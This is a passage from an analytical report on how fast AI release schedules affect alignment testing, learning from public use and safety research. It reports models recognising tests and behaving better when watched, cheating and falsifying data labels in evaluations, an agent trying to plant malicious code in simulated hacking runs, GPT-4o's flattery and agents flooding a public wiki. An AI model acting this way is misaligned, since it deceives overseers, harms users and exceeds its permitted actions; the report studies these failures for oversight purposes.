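| GPT-5.2 | Tests for scheming | Written reasoning | 26.8% | 0.018% in real use |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% | Not given |
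| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% | 36% for Opus 5.5 |

On each kind of measurement, newer models recognise tests more often than older ones. Training seems to be one cause. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, describes a training run in which awareness rose from 2% in an early snapshot to 20.6% in a late one. Some of the alignment training that Apollo studied with OpenAI at least doubled awareness.

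Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models did, so it probably recognises tests more often than its written reasoning shows.

Testers can know how often a model recognises tests without knowing how much its behaviour changes as a result. In a bad case, a model recognises a random share w of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. The true rate of misbehaviour is then the observed rate divided by 1 − w. If w is 43%, the true rate is 1.75 times the observed rate, which is tolerable. If w is 99%, the true rate is 100 times the observed rate, and finding no misbehaviour in 2,300 sessions is only as informative as finding none in 23, which leaves open a misbehaviour rate of about one in eight. Recognition is also unlikely to be random, because the scenarios with the highest stakes tend to be the least believable.

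cheema criticises Anthropic for estimating neither the size nor the direction of the effect on Mythos 5.2. This is a fair complaint, since readers of a system card need that estimate more than they need the 43%. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic had at least described the effects as modest so far, even though the model's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use.

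Outside evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a low cheating score for Fable 5.2 is less reassuring than the same score for an older model.

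A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took actions such as trying to insert malicious code into other people's software projects. This fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and if it attacked only for that reason, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. The institute was still investigating when OpenAI published the card. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting out of bounds, so the belief that a system is simulated is itself a risk.

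### Suppressing recognition

One way to measure the effect is to exclude the tests that a model recognised. OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, dropping every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% when all tasks were included. Astra's advantage therefore did not come from tests it openly recognised, but this method cannot exclude tests it recognised without saying so in its reasoning.

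A more direct method is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested by subtracting a pattern of internal activity that is stronger in tests than in ordinary conversations. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6. In an experiment described by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, this method reduced how often a model mentioned being tested from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the version of the experiment. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

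The natural explanation is that the perfect score depended partly on the model detecting that it was being tested. Another possibility is that subtracting the pattern impaired the model's decisions more generally. Researchers can check this by subtracting an unrelated pattern of the same strength and seeing whether behaviour worsens as much. Even if the first explanation is right, the model still behaved acceptably in more than nine runs out of ten after the change, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on detecting the test. But publishing only the 0% result would have been misleading.

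### What extra weeks would change

Apollo had three days to test Astra, with fast access and visible reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of the model's high evaluation awareness and the limited testing time.

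Three weeks of the same tests would have measured the 0.17% figure more precisely, but would not have shown whether it held outside the tests. Apollo could have used the time better by building more convincing scenarios, or by checking whether the runs in which Astra recognised the test differed from the rest.

If an agent will work on its own for a week, a three-day test cannot cover a full run, however many computers the testers have. Human experts also need time to read transcripts and decide which alarms are real. For short tasks that software can grade reliably, though, a company that wants to find rarer faults can mostly buy more computing power instead of delaying the launch.

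Evaluation awareness would remain a problem even without a deadline. Tests made from real conversations largely avoid it for everyday faults, because models have many chances to commit them in such conversations. Opportunities to do something catastrophic, such as disabling a company's security or copying a model to outside servers, rarely arise there, so testers have to invent them and cannot safely make them real. A capable model that behaved well until it had a genuine opportunity could pass such tests for a year. Ruling that out would take reliable methods for reading a model's internal activity, or a much better understanding of how training shapes its goals, and a release team cannot produce either by adding weeks to its schedule.

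## Learning from models in public use

AI companies admit that tests before release miss some faults. OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, in which it uses what it learns from public use of one model to correct the next. If this works, frequent releases are good for alignment. That depends on whether public use reveals faults the company could not have found otherwise, and whether the company can correct them before it trains the next model.

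### OpenAI's case

In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* why it was releasing weaker systems before more powerful ones. The company was trying to build AGI, which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and it did not want to have only "one shot to get it right". Releasing weaker systems first would let it make mistakes while the stakes were relatively low. A gradual transition would also give people and governments time to see what the technology does, adapt the economy and write regulations.

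In *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It also reported that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. It is unclear how much of that gain came from user feedback, since GPT-4 was a more capable model anyway.

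OpenAI set out the theory behind the policy in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly. On that view, today's systems are useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to justify, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now expected AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

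InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained largely with prompts from GPT-3's customers, is probably the best early example of learning from models in public use. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the company's concrete progress on alignment has mostly been intertwined with general progress in AI, and cites learning from human feedback as an example.

The theory works best when each model differs only slightly from the one before. Frequent releases help, because a model released two months after its predecessor usually resembles it more than one released two years after.

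Some people who are very worried about AI also favour public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay by a forecaster concerned about AI takeover, argues that public release shows what models can do, makes society more aware of them and gives outside safety researchers better models to study. The author also fears that delay widens the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public sees, and thinks releasing a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits.

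### What the critics say

The public bears much of the risk of this kind of learning. In April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a fault seriously harmed one weekly user in 100,000, a release to everyone would harm 5,000 people in the first week. A release to 1% of users would harm about 50, which is probably still enough for the company to notice. Learning from real use is therefore a better argument for releasing a model in stages than for releasing it to everyone at once.

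According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the 2025 document, accusing OpenAI of rewriting its history and arguing that the document tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence may not exist until a model has hurt someone. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from release also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. This is a reason to check whether the company would reach the same conclusion when release is unprofitable, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

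Release can also speed up the race between companies. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. Rivals can use a public model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

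A harder problem is that lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. OpenAI describes such lessons as "useful but not definitive". Pachocki explains that as models become more capable, they work in situations less and less like those in their training, and may not carry over the values they learned. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. Millions of conversations with a weaker model would also teach researchers little about a future model that behaved well only while it believed people were supervising it.

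Companies may also learn only what they need for the next product. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (July 2026), Mowshowitz complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment causes a practical problem for a planned deployment. A developer that works this way can remove one symptom after another without learning why its training keeps producing them.

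Finally, iterative deployment relies on the company being able to withdraw a bad model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers inside its network, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. A company that finds a fault in such a model can publish a better version, but it cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded or monitor how they are used. OpenAI says that a developer should consider, before release, how a malicious person could modify an open-weight model, including by training it further.

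Most of these objections are compatible with learning from real use, as long as the use is limited and reversible. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a new model had revealed failures its tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and training, and restored limited access. OpenAI presented this as support for iterative deployment, but it learned those lessons without releasing the model to the public.

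### GPT-4o's flattering update

The best-documented test of the argument is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

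Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, or roughly one every ten weeks. These updates kept the model's name, so they do not appear in a list of launches, but each involved new post-training and could change the model's behavior.

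For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

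Honest answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

Flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

Training favours the honest answer as long as w is below one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to w do no visible harm separately, but together they raise it from 0 to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which compare their reactions with those of users who don't have it. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

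The company therefore had to choose between the testers' impressions and favourable numbers. It launched the update because the trial users had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

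OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Until April, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked a launch. The company promised to treat such faults, along with problems of reliability and personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to let volunteers try some models early, and to explain known limitations even when an update seemed minor.

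The episode partly supports iterative deployment, because public use exposed the fault within days and OpenAI could reverse the update. But it is weak evidence that only the public could have found the fault. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk, and testers had noticed something odd. The company could easily have tested for flattery before release.

The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI does not blame a deadline either. A longer A/B test would have helped only if OpenAI had also measured something other than immediate approval. Otherwise, it might have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

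### A habit that spread between models

A stranger fault shows how slowly a company can learn, even when users complain early. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. When staff looked for verbal habits that might explain this, a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause.

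The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but the habit of using these words spread to other conversations. Engineers sometimes use a model's answers as examples for later training, so a habit that one reward encourages can get into the training data and grow stronger.

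OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it knew the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction telling the model to avoid them.

OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded a behaviour in one setting, and the model had learned to do it elsewhere. Goblins in a metaphor are harmless, but the same mechanism could spread a tendency to deceive or to ignore instructions. The public helped in a way that an ordinary test could not have, because nobody would have thought to test for goblins. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let behavioural faults block a launch, but that promise could not help with a fault that no one was looking for.

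### From a complaint to a better model

A company first has to notice that something is wrong. Automated monitors can help, as they did with the faulty o4-mini snapshot. OpenAI also monitors agents that customers run through its API. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions, for example when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. The system can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The company advises customers to keep requiring human approval for important actions.

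Monitors look mostly for known problems. To find new ones, OpenAI has models read past conversations, where users' settings allow it, and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong and group similar cases together, as Sheahan (2026) explains in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. In one conversation, ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost data. In another, it repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

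Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec. Searching for such conversations makes breaches easier to find, but it can miss many that don't upset users. Flattery usually pleases people, so this kind of search could easily have missed GPT-4o's flattery.

Once a company has found a pattern, it can write a test for it, search for the cause and change the training. The test is useful for every later model, but the training change helps only models still in development, so people using finished models may need a temporary fix to protect them.

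Some responses take much less time than others:

| Problem | First public signs | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert limits on Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic walked back the policy | 1 day |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | OpenAI restored the previous version | 4 days |
| Poor answers from Claude | Early August 2025 | Anthropic opened an investigation | About 3 weeks |
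| Goblins in ChatGPT | November 2025 | OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality | About 4 months |

The third case involved software bugs rather than alignment, but it shows why the early stages can be slow. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the first complaints were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Among millions of users, some are always unhappy, and a company that investigated every small rise in complaints would spend most of its time on false alarms.

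OpenAI has recently released flagship models about 60 days apart. It can roll back a model or change a system prompt well within that time, but finding the cause of a subtle fault can take longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 after the first complaints about GPT-5.1 and before it published its explanation of the goblins. The next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out almost eight months after GPT-5.1.

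Frequent releases helped OpenAI notice its models' habit of mentioning goblins, because each new model provided another comparison. But if a company starts training the next model before anyone understands the last one's faults, the new model can inherit them. The company could avoid some of this by waiting for the results of an investigation before it starts training. That delay would hardly have been worthwhile for the goblin habit, but it would be for a fault that might be dangerous.

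### What the public contributes

Users find faults that companies miss, partly because there are so many users, and they often publish the evidence. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched transcripts that people had posted online for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not intend. Unlike a laboratory test, such a transcript can show what a model did in an ordinary task. But people post unusual conversations more often than dull ones, so the transcripts are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

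It can also be hard to tell why incident counts rise. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes more than 300 reports in July 2026 of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, nearly twice as many as in June. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, collected the reports. Models may have got worse, but more people may also have been using agents or reporting what the agents did.

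Outsiders can rarely settle such questions because they lack the companies' records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) acknowledge in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model, because users' conversations are private. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies' exclusive access to incident reports and internal measurements makes it nearly impossible to verify their safety claims independently.

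Outsiders can sometimes find traces of AI agents' behaviour on the open internet. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. It disclosed six more incidents under that framework less than two weeks later, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). The researchers strongly influenced what the company disclosed, but only because the agents had left public evidence.

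Companies also pay people to report some faults. OpenAI has a programme that rewards reports of safety problems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, but OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Most users contribute through ordinary feedback. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like being told that the plan is brilliant, then find out months later that it wasn't. The model receives its reward immediately, and nobody goes back to correct the rating. Feedback is therefore more trustworthy on questions users can quickly check, such as whether a piece of code runs, than on advice about their lives. Users who rate responses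 may also differ from those who don't.

Public input can also shape the rules that models are trained to follow. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, invites comments for later versions, and has funded experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. This lets people object to a rule before a model learns it, but OpenAI decides which comments to accept. Better rules would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode, because the Spec already discouraged flattery and OpenAI wasn't testing for it before launch.

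Public criticism can change a company's policy faster than a consultation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with covert limits on its use for AI research, and critics accused the company of "secret sabotage". The company walked back the policy the next day (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The critics had a good case against secrecy, since researchers need to know whether a poor result comes from the model or from a hidden restriction. But they were AI researchers and developers, whose interests may differ from the wider public's. Limiting a model's use for AI research is also one way to keep its public release from speeding up the AI race.

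Retiring a model can provoke protests too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users who had grown attached to the older model objected. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, but removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite further protests.

These protests are difficult to interpret as feedback on alignment. Sheahan found that GPT-5's faults more often involved its tone, which fitted complaints that it was less warm than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 also made fewer false statements and responded better to people in distress. Users could easily feel the loss of warmth, but few would notice that the model was making fewer false statements. A company that acted on the protests alone might therefore bring back some of the behaviour it had been trying to correct.

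The protesters still had a reasonable complaint that the change was too sudden. People who rely on a model for work or personal support need time to adjust, and OpenAI had justified iterative deployment partly by saying it gave society that time. Fast release schedules make adjusting harder because companies also retire models sooner.

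## Which alignment research gets done and published

Frequent releases shape how alignment staff spend the weeks before a launch. It is harder to tell whether they also shape which questions researchers study. A company may have no papers on a topic because the work won't help with its next model, because it thinks the topic is unpromising, or because it studied the topic and didn't publish the results. Much of the evidence comes from counts of published papers, which cannot distinguish between these explanations.

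### What companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one topic and considered whether work on that topic would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. The table shows how many papers they assigned to each topic and how they judged its benefit to products.

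| Topic | Papers | Benefit to products |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Large and quick: models become much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Customers can use models for riskier work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some lessons about making models more capable |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly negative, if agents become less capable |
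| Honesty | 3 | Large: models become more dependable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Unlikely for current models |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Small |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Small |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 | Agents cooperate better |

The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on an eleventh topic, AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, safety by design and interactions between AI systems. Research on model organisms, for instance, could alarm the public, encourage regulation and make a company more liable for dangers it could be shown to have known about.

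Usefulness to products explains only some of these numbers. Only three papers were about honesty, which would improve products a great deal, while 19 were about interpretability, which benefits products indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than its commercial interests.

Their analysis touches on timing mainly in the first topic. They predicted that companies would prefer feedback methods that already work, because these would bring benefits sooner than more speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. They did not measure whether this happened. A launch every two months gives a company a reason to be impatient, but so do investors and rivals.

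Commercial pressure can also draw researchers towards a topic, and some of the neglected ones have since attracted work. Anthropic has used model organisms to test its automated audit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now monitor their own agents for misbehaviour, which is close to what AI control proposes. Companies took up both kinds of work once they needed it to test and use more capable models.

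A larger count, by Strauss and colleagues, started with 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. A keyword search removed about half. The researchers then used an OpenAI model to pick out the papers on safety or reliability from their titles and abstracts. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and a model sorted each into one of eight categories. For most of the analysis, the researchers divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors.

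The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and testing, which mostly concern models before deployment. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to risks in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial applications, and factual errors. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Six company papers and sixteen university papers dealt with behaviour such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots. The data end a month before the public release of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

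Release schedules probably don't explain most of the gap in research on risks in use. Universities have no models to launch, yet the share of their research on these risks was only slightly higher than companies'. Lack of data is a likelier reason for universities. Companies have the data, and Strauss and colleagues attribute how little companies publish on these risks to commercial incentives and to AI safety's traditional focus on extreme future risks.

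Some of the contrast also comes from the definitions. Strauss and colleagues labelled their alignment category "pre-deployment" from the start. The model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion in that category or in others, although users meet these faults every day. The keyword searches were also narrow. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentions only doctors and patients.

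Companies' choices about what to study also affect research elsewhere. Their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for universities' papers, so a university researcher who builds on the most cited work will often be building on a topic a company chose.

Both studies show that companies publish a lot on making models behave well and testing them, and less on how models affect people after release. This is consistent with release schedules shaping research priorities, but a company that released one model every two years could show the same pattern. Neither study compares periods of fast and slow release, or companies with different schedules, and both end before flagship launches reached their current pace.

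### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Budgets provide more direct evidence than papers do. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. No such system existed, so the work was not preparation for a launch. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher.

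OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

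The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI was still on schedule when it closed the team.

The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team had received a fifth of that amount every year while OpenAI's total supply doubled annually (an invented rate), the team's share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

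Leike resigned the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. This is the clearest testimony from a senior insider that product work crowded out long-term alignment research.

Office politics may also have contributed. In November 2023 Sutskever, an OpenAI board member, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems then got worse, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning. Office politics and commercial pressure are compatible explanations, because a team preparing a launch can justify a request for more chips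 by the sales at stake, whereas a team working on systems that don't exist yet depends much more on support from someone powerful.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing a different research programme. They wanted safety work to "match the stakes of each new model", with a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a much greater emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Altman and Brockman openly tied their alignment agenda to the company's models because they thought researchers would learn more from real systems than from theory, rather than out of haste. As with iterative deployment, these lessons may not carry over to much stronger models.

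OpenAI moved the remaining members of the team into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to be sceptical but saw a possible advantage in the change. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can get their methods into it more easily than a separate team can, but they are also easier to reassign when a launch is running late. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

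### Anthropic moves its staff

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of others had been moved indefinitely in the preceding months.

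For comparison, Superalignment had about 25 members when it closed. Anthropic transferred these employees from the teams that produce its new models and delayed its next model at the same time, which is good evidence that building models and making them safe compete for the same people.

Anthropic's transfer of 100 staff is weaker evidence about alignment research. The company has not said how many of them will work on alignment and how many on protecting its models from theft. Engineers who speed up training are not automatically good at studying deception, though they may be very good at building the software such studies need. The transfer had also barely begun by early December, and *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as a plan. The new staff would change the long-term research agenda much only if they worked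 on questions that no launch depends on, rather than on testing the next model faster.

### What stays unpublished

Companies have several reasons to keep safety research to themselves. Delaney and colleagues point out that a method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it helps rivals. A paper on resisting attacks can also help attackers. And researchers sometimes don't want to spend weeks writing up a result. Frequent launches probably make this worse, because researchers who finish work on one model are soon needed on another, but no study has measured the effect.

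Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions in their sample published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. Google DeepMind's output fell most steeply. Strauss and colleagues cite a press report suggesting that DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, and add that it has changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models. Competition is a plausible explanation for DeepMind's decline, but three of the universities also published noticeably less, so something else may have contributed.

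Other work is published quickly, but outside journals. Anthropic's *Alignment* page links to the team's blog and to reports on the company's website, including one from 9 October 2026 about unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use. System cards also contain a great deal of alignment research.

Publishing findings without journal review is sensible when the model they describe will have a successor in two months. If a journal took a year to review such a paper, about six newer flagship models would be out by the time it was published. Readers also learn about failed tests and odd results that might never have appeared in a paper. The drawback is that no independent reviewer can demand another experiment before publication, and the publisher has a commercial interest in the model because it is selling it.

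The paper counts are less reliable because they omit much of the work most closely tied to releases. Delaney and colleagues left out anything a company had not presented as a paper, and Strauss and colleagues counted research posts by Anthropic and OpenAI but excluded system cards. If release work has grown at the expense of other research, these counts would understate the change.

Counting papers can also miss important work by accident. The influential InstructGPT paper appeared in Strauss and colleagues' data only as an earlier announcement with no citations. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on interactions between AI systems, though they knew DeepMind had published related work that their search terms and authorship rules missed.

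### Outside researchers and disappearing models

Researchers outside the companies usually get a model on launch day, when its successor is already in preparation, and they have to design, run and publish a study before the model becomes outdated or unavailable. For example, a study that began when Claude Opus 4.1 came out and was published a year later would have appeared just as the model left Anthropic's API.

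*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how outdated the models in published research are. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They compared each model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The tested model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The gap between tested models and the best available ones has been growing by about 4 points a year.

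The headline figure may be too high. Most papers do not say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. Among 746 papers that gave the date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may be unusually careful in other respects, and the gap for everyone else is uncertain.

Release schedules are also only one possible cause. Many researchers tested a cheaper model when a more capable one from the same family was already available, perhaps because of cost or access. Gringras and Salahshoor do not try to establish why. They found that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested, which can mislead readers. Their sample does not cover alignment research as a field. An old alignment result can mislead in either direction, because the company may have corrected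 the fault a paper describes, or a reassuring result may no longer hold for a newer model that is better at recognising tests.

Journals seem to lag further behind new models than conferences do. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Since 2023, between 57% and 63% of papers at the three main conferences have used a commercial model that only its owner can run. In two leading journals, at least 70% of papers still used the kinds of models researchers relied on before ChatGPT, and far fewer used newer ones. Dong and colleagues think this may be because journals publish more slowly.

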